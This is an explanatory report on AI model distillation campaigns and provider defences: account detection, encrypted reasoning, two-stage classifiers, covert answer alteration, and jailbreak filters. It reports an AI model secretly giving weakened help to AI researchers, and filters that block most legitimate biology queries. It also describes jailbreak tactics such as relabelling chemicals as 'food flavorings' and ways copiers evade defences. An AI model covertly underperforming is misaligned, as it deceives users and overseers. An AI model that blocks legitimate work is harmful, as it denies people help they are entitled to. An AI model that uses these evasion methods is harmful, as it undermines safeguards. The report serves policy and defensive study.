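Using the accounts at their maximum from the start also suggests distillation, because the group opened them for this one job and has no reason to start slowly. A distiller can avoid this sign by buying older accounts or unused quotas on the grey market.

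The group sends one request every three seconds, day and night. That is odd for 40 individual subscribers but ordinary for a university with one institutional contract. The Alibaba campaign's request rate was 22 times higher, but a provider would see this only after linking thousands of accounts.

So for the same research, the group fails all three tests if it uses personal subscriptions, but might fail only the second if it buys access as an institution.

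The later parts of the advisory contain further signs, which SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site, summarised in *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They include similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic. The group would show all of these. Taken together with the signs in Anthropic's cases, its record might look like this:

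| Sign | What the provider finds | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | 200,000 requests in a fixed format, on a few skills | Against |
| Choice of model | Frequent switching, to compare several models | Against |
| Timing | One script feeds all 40 accounts | Against |
| Payment | One university card | Against, until the provider confirms who owns it |
| Network | University addresses in a country that Anthropic serves | For |
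| Names | Real researchers with staff pages | For |
| Reaction to a block | An email to customer support | For |
| Outside evidence | A grant and an earlier published benchmark | For |

The evidence that the group is legitimate is mostly about who it is, while the evidence of misuse is about how it uses the model. The exception is how the group reacts to being blocked, which can also help clear it. The agencies describe distillers whose systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, whereas an honest group is more likely to complain. But the provider sees this reaction only after it has interrupted the group's work.

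A university connection is evidence of legitimate use only if the provider verifies it. Anthropic found that people setting up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, and it has tightened verification for all three. The real university group faces more checks because others have posed as groups like it.

Verifying the researchers' identities would not stop a doctoral student from training a small model on their 200,000 stored answers after the benchmark is finished. If the provider wrongly decided that the group was distilling and secretly altered the answers it sent them, as the agencies recommend for suspects, the benchmark results would be wrong and the group might publish them. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but the provider first has to recognise that a user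 belongs to one of these groups.

The more common groups like this are compared with real campaigns, the more of the provider's flags would fall on them, as in the base-rate calculation for a million accounts. Nobody has published how common either is.

### Sharing information between providers

Distillers also spread their work across several model providers, cloud platforms and resellers, so each company sees only part of it. The agencies therefore want these companies to compare their records. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities.

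Pooling records across providers would help against a proxy whose accounts look small on every platform. But it would also make the university group, which sends the same benchmark to Claude, GPT and Gemini within days to compare them, look like a coordinated campaign. Mistakes can spread as well. If Anthropic wrongly flags the group and passes on its network addresses and payment details, OpenAI and Google may close its accounts without having seen anything wrong themselves. A useful scheme would therefore need a way to withdraw a flag and tell every recipient that it was mistaken.

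SecureWorld points out that rival AI companies have no established way of sharing on this scale, and that the agencies did not say who should convene such an arrangement or what legal protection its members would have.

In April 2026, the White House had promised help with this in a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the administration planned to share information with US AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation and to help the companies coordinate. It was also exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would worry Chinese labs.

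Kratsios was more hopeful. He argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) later gave this view some support, with early evidence that the company's new methods reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99%.

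Export law currently offers little help. Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that sending queries through an API does not count as exporting the model. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to some foreign use of US technology through cloud services where that use could seriously endanger national security. The bill was in committee when Osmonbekov wrote in June. Such a law would make a customer's location and ownership matter more, but it would not help show whether a domestic customer was distilling.

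### The replies and the critics

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and none of the six companies in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, rejected the accusations and called them a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI.

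In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the agencies later alleged that the company had used the data to train its Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian noted that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July.

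The 15-day gap doesn't rule out the possibility that Moonshot used Fable for K3. Freifeld reported that Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models worldwide after the US government restricted them on 12 June, so some customers must have had access before then, more than a month before K3's launch. A developer can also add distilled answers late in training, which takes much less time than building a model from the start. Anthropic has since reported that one of the distillation cases it disrupted involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class. None of this proves that Moonshot used Fable.

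Other critics objected to calling the copying theft. The AI experts in Shen's article called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. This is a good response to Kratsios, who spoke of stealing proprietary technology, but a weaker one to Anthropic, whose complaint is based on fraudulent accounts and evaded access restrictions. Those would be violations even if anyone were free to copy the output, much as LawAI argued.

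Many people also called the complaint hypocritical. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who alleged that it had downloaded their books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. Anthropic also faced a case over scraping content from Reddit. US AI companies have defended training on other people's work as fair use while forbidding rivals to train on theirs.

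One possible answer to the charge of hypocrisy is that reading what others have published differs from opening thousands of accounts under false names. That distinction is weaker for material taken from pirate libraries, which isn't openly offered either. The charge bears on how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, and perhaps on what the law should protect, but not on whether the campaigns took place.

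The accusation of lobbying matters more for the evidence, because lobbying would give Anthropic a motive to exaggerate. Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) noted that the company argued for export controls on chips in the same post as its February accusations. The post said that the Chinese labs' rapid progress depended partly on copying and so did not show that the controls had failed. Anthropic wrote to the senators in June ahead of a hearing on AI, and its head of policy urged Congress to respond with controls on advanced computing. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of $1 trillion.

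Anthropic's share sale did give it a motive to publicize the Alibaba affair, but the publicity could also hurt the sale. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that the affair could make Anthropic look strategically important to investors, or make them doubt that it could protect its profits. He expected the doubt to dominate. A company that cared only about its share sale might therefore have kept quiet.

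OpenAI and Google have also reported such campaigns. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that OpenAI told a congressional committee in February about DeepSeek employees who had got around its access restrictions, and that Google documented similar attempts against Gemini. OpenAI reported another coordinated campaign in September. These reports make it much more likely that large-scale copying is real, but they are weaker evidence of who was behind any particular campaign, because OpenAI and Google compete with the same Chinese companies as Anthropic and have similar reasons to want them restrained.

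The joint advisory is weaker support because it is not clearly independent or careful. Some of its details, such as MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, match what Anthropic had published months earlier, and the agencies cite industry disclosures about networks of tens of thousands of accounts. They say that DeepSeek copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was available until August 2025 or later. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released openly under a licence that permits reuse. The agencies claim only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the document that the state directed them.

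Outsiders cannot check the attributions. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome, but it described the evidence and did not release the network addresses, the metadata or a sample of the accounts. It has good reasons to withhold some of this, because the records contain personal data and releasing them would show distillers what to hide. An independent auditor could examine the records in confidence and count the accounts that Anthropic first suspected and later cleared. The February post does not give that number, or the number of the 24,000 accounts that carried requests from a proxy's ordinary customers.

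## Guarding hidden reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI

Just Security notes that when a provider closes accounts used to copy its model, new ones can replace them within hours. During 2026 Anthropic therefore also began to limit what every account can get from Claude. Most of the new limits protect hidden reasoning, the working that a model writes before its answer and that the provider withholds or summarises.

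### What a copier learns from the reasoning

Suppose Claude repairs a program by changing one line. The copier's model, known as the student, can learn from the answer alone that this line was wrong. The reasoning might show that Claude first suspected the database, ran a test that ruled it out, and then traced the fault to a date format. A student that imitates thousands of such records can learn how to look for faults, which helps more with programs it has never seen.

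Anthropic measured the difference by training student models on either the full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Models trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems, and those trained on summaries solved 71.8%. Training on the full reasoning therefore led to about 30% fewer failures.

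Summaries therefore withhold something valuable, but a copier may still learn a good deal from them. How much depends on what the student model could do before training on any of Claude's output, which these two scores don't measure. The scores also cover only programming.

A provider could protect itself more fully by stopping the model from reasoning, but this would make the model far less useful. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences that act on a model's output, and most failed to stop even naive copying. Only removing the reasoning worked, and it cut the model's own accuracy in maths from 78.4% to 12.6%.

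*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI, for its o-series models, and Anthropic, for Claude 4, show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek sent requests through third-party routers that disguised their origin. Hiding the reasoning helps against such tactics because the copier gets only the summary, whichever route the request takes.

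### Preserved thinking

Anthropic can't simply withhold Claude's reasoning from customers, because their software has to send it back with later requests. In a conversation of several turns, each request includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the tools Claude may use, all the earlier messages and Claude's earlier reasoning. Without that reasoning, Claude would have a record of its earlier actions but not the reasons for them.

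Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer can store and send back but not read. Each block also carries a signature that lets the API confirm it came from Claude. Neither measure stops a customer from editing the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes editing earlier turns as a common technique in distillation campaigns.

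The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Suppose a programming agent sends Claude a bug report, and Claude returns a thinking block and a request to run the tests. The agent runs them and sends back the bug report, the thinking block and the test results. This request passes because the agent only added to the end of the conversation. If the agent had shortened the bug report, the API would have returned an error.

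A developer can instead have the API drop the affected blocks. Claude then continues without seeing why it asked for the tests, and the response lists the dropped blocks.

The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation from them. This spared established customers a sudden change, but it made older accounts more valuable to copiers, who can buy them on the grey market. Applying the check to every account on the newest models removes the advantage of buying an older one.

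Anthropic's check rejects the same edit to a conversation whether the customer is a bank or someone trying to copy the model, so Anthropic doesn't have to guess the customer's purpose and risk being wrong. The drawback is that the check inconveniences every honest developer whose software makes such edits, while a classifier would have flagged only a few of them.

### Limits on moving reasoning between models and accounts

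Anthropic also restricts which models can receive a thinking block. Older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones, according to 许, and Anthropic limits transfers from advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards. Developers often save money by having an expensive model plan a job and a cheaper one carry it out. Under these restrictions, the cheaper model may receive the plan without the reasoning behind it.

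On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a reasoning block, or an account linked to it, can use the reasoning inside. If any other account sends the block, the API drops the reasoning and continues without an error. Anthropic says that a leaked conversation therefore no longer exposes private information in the encrypted reasoning, and that a copier whose account is closed can't carry on with the same material from a new one.

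According to the technical guide to the change, also titled *Preserved thinking*, a customer's whole organisation counts as one account on Anthropic's own API, but on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, each AWS account counts separately. Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same organisation on AWS, Google Cloud or its own platform, so a large company should notice little. There is no such link between a consultant and a client who takes over a half-finished session, or between 40 researchers with personal accounts. Their sessions still work after a handover, but Claude may respond more slowly and use more tokens.

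On several models, the API can also omit reasoning generated under an account that is no longer in good standing. This hinders someone banned for copying, but a mistaken ban can also affect people Anthropic never suspected. If Anthropic wrongly bans a researcher, a colleague who continues the researcher's session may lose the reasoning too.

### The classifier and its 0.1%

Preserved thinking doesn't stop every attempt to obtain reasoning, so Anthropic also runs a two-stage classifier that blocks requests for it. This distillation classifier probably follows the design that Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes for the company's safeguards against harmful answers. In that design, a first stage that uses little compute screens every exchange, and only those it flags go to a slower and more accurate second stage. Frequent mistakes are acceptable in the first stage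 because it doesn't refuse anything.

Suppose the first stage wrongly flags 20,000 of a million legitimate requests, and the second stage clears 96% of the flagged requests. The system then wrongly blocks 800 requests, a false-positive rate of 0.08%, and the expensive second stage examines only about one request in fifty.

Anthropic says its classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. 许 adds that this is close to the rate for Anthropic's safeguard against help with biological weapons. Neither 许 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) makes clear whether the figure is a share of legitimate requests or of legitimate users. It is probably a share of requests, because the classifier judges and blocks requests. If so, a company whose agents send 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have nearly 100 of them blocked daily at that rate.

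It also matters which legitimate requests Anthropic counted. Most customers never ask about Claude's reasoning, so this classifier is unlikely to block them. Suppose one legitimate request in 500 does ask, perhaps because a tutor wants a worked solution explained or a safety researcher is studying how Claude reaches its answers. If the classifier wrongly blocked 40% of those requests and no others, its false-positive rate over all legitimate requests would be 0.08%, and Anthropic's claim would still be true. A separate false-positive rate for requests that mention reasoning would show whether this happens.

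### How much the defences have achieved

Anthropic's estimate that distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data refers to reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the number extracted is "10 to 100 times lower". Distillers could still be getting anywhere from a hundredth to a tenth of what they got before, so the estimate is much less precise than the percentages make it look.

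Radar Digital points out that the estimate comes from Anthropic itself. The company can count only the extraction it recognises, so any copying that evades detection makes the reduction look larger than it is. Suppose distillers used to take 100 million reasoning tokens a week, all of which Anthropic noticed. If they now take one million that it notices and nine million that it doesn't, Anthropic would measure a 99% cut when the actual cut was 90%.

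The figure also leaves out summaries and final answers. A distiller who loses 99% of the full reasoning can still collect these, and the student trained on summaries still solved 71.8% of the software problems. The copied data therefore probably loses much less than 99% of its value.

According to Radar Digital, Anthropic also acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the whole set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. The first uncertainty is more serious, because the companies Anthropic accuses have the money and staff for such an attempt. But delaying them by months would still be useful, because new models appear every few weeks.

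The evidence that Anthropic believes in its defences is stronger than the evidence that they work as well as it estimates. The company reportedly gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens by turning distillers away. It also said that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying Claude, but a provider that cared only about this quarter's sales would keep serving distillers.

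Anthropic also argues publicly on safety grounds that distilled models approach the abilities of the originals without comparable safeguards. It says that Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Anthropic wants other developers and hosting services to adopt similar defences, because copiers can otherwise move to whichever model is easiest to copy. A fall in extraction from Claude may partly reflect copiers moving to other models.

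### The bill for honest developers

Developers edit earlier context because long conversations become slow, expensive and eventually too long for the model to process. An agent repairing a large program may open hundreds of files, most of them irrelevant. A common solution is compaction, in which the developer's software replaces the oldest part of the conversation with a short summary. Software may also insert a reminder of the rules, or add a database tool only when the agent reaches the stage that needs one. To the API provider, each of these looks like a customer editing the conversation history.

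Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses and offers replacements. Its compaction feature summarises older turns, keeps the latest ones word for word and can prepare the summary while the agent continues working. Another feature lets developers add or remove tools without changing earlier messages. Both features are in beta and may change, and developers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to check whether their platform offers them. Customers who use Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, do not need to do anything.

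A developer with one simple agent may finish the change in an afternoon. The change is harder for a company whose software does its own compaction for models from several providers, because the company now needs a separate method for Claude. It also loses some control over what the summary keeps.

Developers who haven't yet adapted their software can let the API drop the reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase output tokens. Suppose Claude has to redo 3,000 tokens of reasoning each time the software trims the conversation, and this happens ten times in a session. At an assumed $25 per million output tokens, the extra 30,000 tokens cost 75 cents. That is little for one programmer, but a service that runs 2,000 sessions a day would pay an extra $1,500 daily. Some developers may still end up better off, because keeping conversations unchanged lets the API reuse stored prompts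 more often, which saves money and time.

Wrongly blocked requests can also cost customers money. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says that when the company released Fable 5, it spared customers the token costs in most cases where a safeguard blocked a request and another model took over. Since 24 September 2026, Anthropic has again charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, including suspected distillation, but only when the safeguard's measured false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

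Charging for failed attempts makes sense against a distiller who tries hundreds of variations in the hope that one gets through. If each attempt costs 50 cents and one in 200 succeeds, a success costs $100, compared with 50 cents if failures were free. This deters distillers who pay the bill, but not those who use stolen cards or free credits, as many of the proxy services do. Anthropic also imposes stricter usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and these work however the customer pays.

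The charge for wrongly blocked requests is negligible for an average honest customer. Someone who sends 10,000 requests a day at 50 cents each spends $5,000, at most $5 of it on wrongly blocked requests. At the same volume and price, the tutoring company in the earlier example, whose requests fail 40% of the time, would pay $2,000 a day for failed requests. Repeated failures might also subject it to the stricter limits meant for copiers. Because the 0.1% condition protects customers only as a group, a refund after a successful appeal would better protect those who suffer the errors.

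### Secretly worse answers

Blocks and bans also alert the copier, who can then switch to another account or route. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to reduce what the campaigns gain. A copier who doesn't notice keeps paying for answers that are poor training data, and may find out only after training a student model on them. The provider also gains time to watch the campaign and find more of its accounts.

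Covert alteration works only if the copier doesn't notice it, and the same advisory says that Chinese companies already have sophisticated ways of checking data quality to detect such countermeasures. It may fool honest users for longer than it fools copiers, because a company that collects millions of answers through hundreds of accounts has the means and motive to check them, and a doctoral student with one account has neither.

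Suppose a safety team tests whether a new version of a model is less reliable than the old one by asking each 1,000 questions. Both would normally get 800 right. The provider mistakes the team's queries to the new version for distillation and alters the answers, making a fifth of the correct ones wrong. The team counts 640 correct answers and reports a serious decline that never happened. Blocking the team instead would have delayed the study without making its result false.

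A provider that covertly degrades its answers would also hear about fewer of its mistakes. People who lose access complain, and some of their complaints reveal false positives, but people who receive slightly worse answers usually blame the model or themselves. A low number of reported errors would therefore not show that the provider's classifier was accurate.

Altering answers to spoil a copy works only if the answers stay useful to the people reading them, and the evidence so far is discouraging. *DistillGuard* found that changes which preserve an answer's meaning also preserve its value for training, so changes that spoil the training data are likely to spoil the answer for a reader too.

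Providers already use covert measures against copiers, though not necessarily in the form the agencies recommend. Libon and colleagues cite a leak of Claude Code's source code, which exposed a defence that silently adds descriptions of invented tools to the instructions Claude receives. These additions do not necessarily make any answer wrong.

### How to tell whether such a defence works

Libon and colleagues argue that calling a defence effective means little without saying how strong a copier it has to withstand. They describe a copier by its query budget $Q$, the number of requests it can make; its data budget $D$, the number of different questions it has; and its interface profile $P$, what the API lets a customer send and see. They place no limit on what the copier does afterwards on its own computers, because the provider can't prevent it.

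To show how much these assumptions matter, they re-examined antidistillation sampling, a method that alters answers as the model writes them. A language model chooses each token from a list of likely candidates. The method shifts the choice towards tokens that would make a student worse, using a small stand-in student to estimate which tokens those are. A setting controls how strong the shift is. In the original tests, the method cut a student's accuracy by about 40%, but it also cut the protected model's accuracy by 20%.

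Those tests assumed a copier that asked the model each question once and trained on the response. Libon and colleagues used the same models and 5,231 school maths problems, but gave the copier slightly more to work with. They tried five strengths of the defence, all mild enough that the protected model kept at least 70% accuracy.

| What the copier can do | What happened to the student |
|---|---|
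| Ask each question once and use the raw answers | Accuracy about 40% lower |
| Also clean up the answers afterwards | Much of the loss recovered, with no extra requests |
| Also make twice as many requests as it has questions | Almost full recovery at the three weakest strengths |
| Also use one more input feature, with a larger query budget | Almost full recovery at all five strengths |

Some commercial APIs offer the extra feature, though Anthropic has removed it from its newer models. A provider that tested the defence without the feature could have sold access that included it and believed itself safe. Libon and colleagues consider this worse than having no defence, because false confidence may stop the provider from looking for a better one.

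They also propose a way of setting the query budget that takes honest users into account. If altered answers are sometimes wrong, an honest user has to ask again. A copier should be allowed at least as many attempts, so

$$Q = D \times \bar{n},$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of requests an honest user needs to get a correct answer. If every answer had a 70% chance of being right, $\bar{n}$ would be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and a copier with 5,231 questions would get about 7,470 requests. A stronger alteration gives worse answers, which raises $\bar{n}$ and with it the copier's budget. At the stronger settings, a copier with this budget recovered almost all of the student's accuracy. The defence had in effect imposed a cost on honest users that bought almost no protection.

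The experiment used small open models and one kind of maths problem, so it doesn't show that the defences at Anthropic or OpenAI would fail in the same way. The budget calculation also doesn't quite fit the agencies' advice, which is to alter answers only for suspects. Most honest users would then receive normal answers and never need to retry. But honest users whom the classifier wrongly flagged wouldn't know to retry, and might have no way to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Altering only suspects' answers limits the harm to these users, but leaves each of them worse off than a ban would.

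The same three terms help in judging Anthropic's October measures. Usage limits reduce $Q$, although a network of accounts can raise it again. Preserved thinking narrows $P$, and the effect of a single input feature in the experiment suggests that this is a sensible approach. The estimated cut of 90 to 99% applies to the copiers Anthropic has encountered, with the budgets and methods they used. A useful test would be to pay outside specialists to attack the complete system, with hundreds of accounts and several months to adapt, and to publish how much reasoning they obtained.

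Covert alteration is hardest to justify when the only evidence is heavy or repetitive use, because honest researchers look most like copiers in this respect. It is easier to justify when a provider has established that an account uses a false identity and belongs to a known campaign, and would otherwise ban it. Even then, the provider should record which answers it altered so that it can tell the customer which data to discard if it was wrong about the account.

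## Automatic filters, account bans and the researchers they catch

Anthropic built its best-documented filters to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude's training leads it to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, wordings that get around this training. A filter outside the model can block an answer that Claude would otherwise give.

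Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) presents the first generation, which had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples that followed a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but they raised computing costs by 23.7%.

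Classifiers that judged requests and answers separately missed some misuse. Attackers got Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't seen the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem with a classifier that reads both together. It needed 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers, so the team put a filter that uses less computing in front of it.

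### How the two stages divide the work

As Claude writes an answer, it computes many numbers for every token. The screen, called a probe, multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score for how harmful the exchange looks. It averages the score over recent tokens so that one alarming word does not trigger it. The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the numbers anyway.

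If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer so far. Anthropic adapted this classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A higher score means the exchange looks more harmful. Suppose a medical student asks how doctors treat nerve gas poisoning, and the probe gives a score of 2, which is high enough to escalate the exchange to the larger classifier. If that classifier gives −4, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7. With a refusal threshold of zero, Claude continues answering and the student sees no interruption.

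Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

The probe can raise many false alarms but must miss few dangerous exchanges, because the larger classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags. If the probe catches 99% of dangerous exchanges and the larger classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 94%. Lowering the probe's threshold makes it flag more of the dangerous exchanges, and most of the extra false alarms only use more computing time.

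### What the published refusal rates count

Anthropic has published several refusal rates for these filters, and they don't all count the same thing.

| System | Refusals | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 study | 0.073% | Queries in real traffic |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 0.038% | Queries in real traffic |
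| Two stages, without the probe | 0.036% | Queries in real traffic |
| Two stages, with the probe | 0.050% | Queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 |

Anthropic describes the newest refusal rate, 0.05%, as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the 0.38% was only 19 conversations out of 5,000, and Anthropic said at the time that the increase was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for the older design, the drop is about a third. The two-stage system without the probe refused less than the newest system.

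The probe clearly reduced the cost, to about an eighth of that of the earlier two-stage system. It may also have improved protection. Paid testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts against the newest system, compared with five in 569,000 against the version without the probe. At the earlier rate, they would have found fewer than two in the newest system, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

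The 0.05% includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones, so the average false-positive rate per request can be no higher than that. As with the distillation classifier, though, a low average can hide a high rate in one field. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they give no refusal rate for working scientists.

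### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, with much broader filters. When the classifiers flagged a request on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic called this "a far better experience than an outright refusal". In Anthropic's own applications, the switch was automatic and users saw a notice. Developers who used the API got a refusal unless they had set up the fallback.

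Anthropic said that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned them conservatively to release the model sooner. The 5% figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.05%, which counts queries. If every session had 20 queries and queries were flagged at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of queries, or about five times the earlier rate.

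One flag in a session can make another more likely. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and Claude's memory of the user. After a switch, the conversation stays with the less capable model. A user who switches back may trigger the filter again, because the original request is still part of the conversation.

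A filter can also block a request because of text the user didn't type, such as Claude's memory. If the memory records that a user studies epidemics, a harmless question about something else might trigger the filter.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Anthropic deliberately set its filters to block almost all biology queries at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. Anthropic argued that the damage from a biological weapon could be catastrophic, whereas a biologist whose query was blocked still got an answer from a capable model.

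That is a reasonable argument for a temporary measure, and Anthropic did narrow the filter. It rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice, retrained it, and announced in August that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Students, clinicians, and patients asking about lab results gained most. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a model less capable in biology, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

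The August announcement also shows how a low published error rate can leave out the blocks these scientists face. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope, and that scope includes dual-use research. Someone looking for a blood-pressure drug in snake venom, which is how scientists developed captopril, may therefore lose access to the better model without the block being counted as an error, though a customer would reasonably say that a legitimate request had been blocked. Under this definition, the false-positive rate can be close to zero even if the classifier blocks every toxicologist.

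### The hidden limits on AI research

AI researchers complained that Anthropic was limiting their answers without telling them. In a paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card (the document that reports a model's safety tests), Anthropic wrote that the model would give deliberately weakened help with cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nearly all of those requests would come from AI researchers, who are a small profession.

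The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called the secrecy "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-science". Some AI safety experts who usually side with the company also objected. A researcher who asks Fable 5 to find a fault in training code and gets a weakened answer may conclude that the code is fine, or that the model is worse at this work than it is. Like a suspected distiller who gets secretly altered answers, the researcher has no reason to check or complain.

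Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. It said it had "made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible too. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Making the limits visible addressed the complaint about deception, but critics still objected to the limits themselves. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research while hindering others from doing the same, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted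 Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

A more accurate classifier would not settle this dispute. Anthropic set the limits to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms, but a safety researcher who trains large models to study how they fail needs some of the same infrastructure as a developer trying to build the most powerful model. According to the later help page, the filter applies only to a "narrow set" of tasks, including distributed training and AI chip design. This reduces the number of researchers affected but doesn't help the classifier distinguish between the two purposes.

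### What the ban figures show

Customers lose more from a ban than from a blocked request, because a ban removes the whole account rather than one answer. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Previous editions of the hub give earlier figures, and the campaign group No AI Lockout quotes the number of bans for late 2025.

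| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals | Bans reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

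For 2026, 10.6% of appeals succeeded (42,000 out of 398,000), and Anthropic reversed 0.4% of all bans (42,000 out of 11.4 million). Neither percentage is a false-positive rate, and the first covers only people who appealed. Calculating the false-positive rate per account requires the number of wrongly banned accounts and the number of legitimate accounts, and Anthropic publishes neither.

Anthropic's appeal figures give a rough idea of how many bans could have been wrong. Only 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. If all of those bans, and no others, were mistakes, that is the total. If accounts that didn't appeal were wrongly banned at the same rate as those that did, the total would be about 1.2 million. On a service with 200 million legitimate accounts, a number chosen only for illustration, those totals would give false-positive rates of about 0.02% and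 0.6%.

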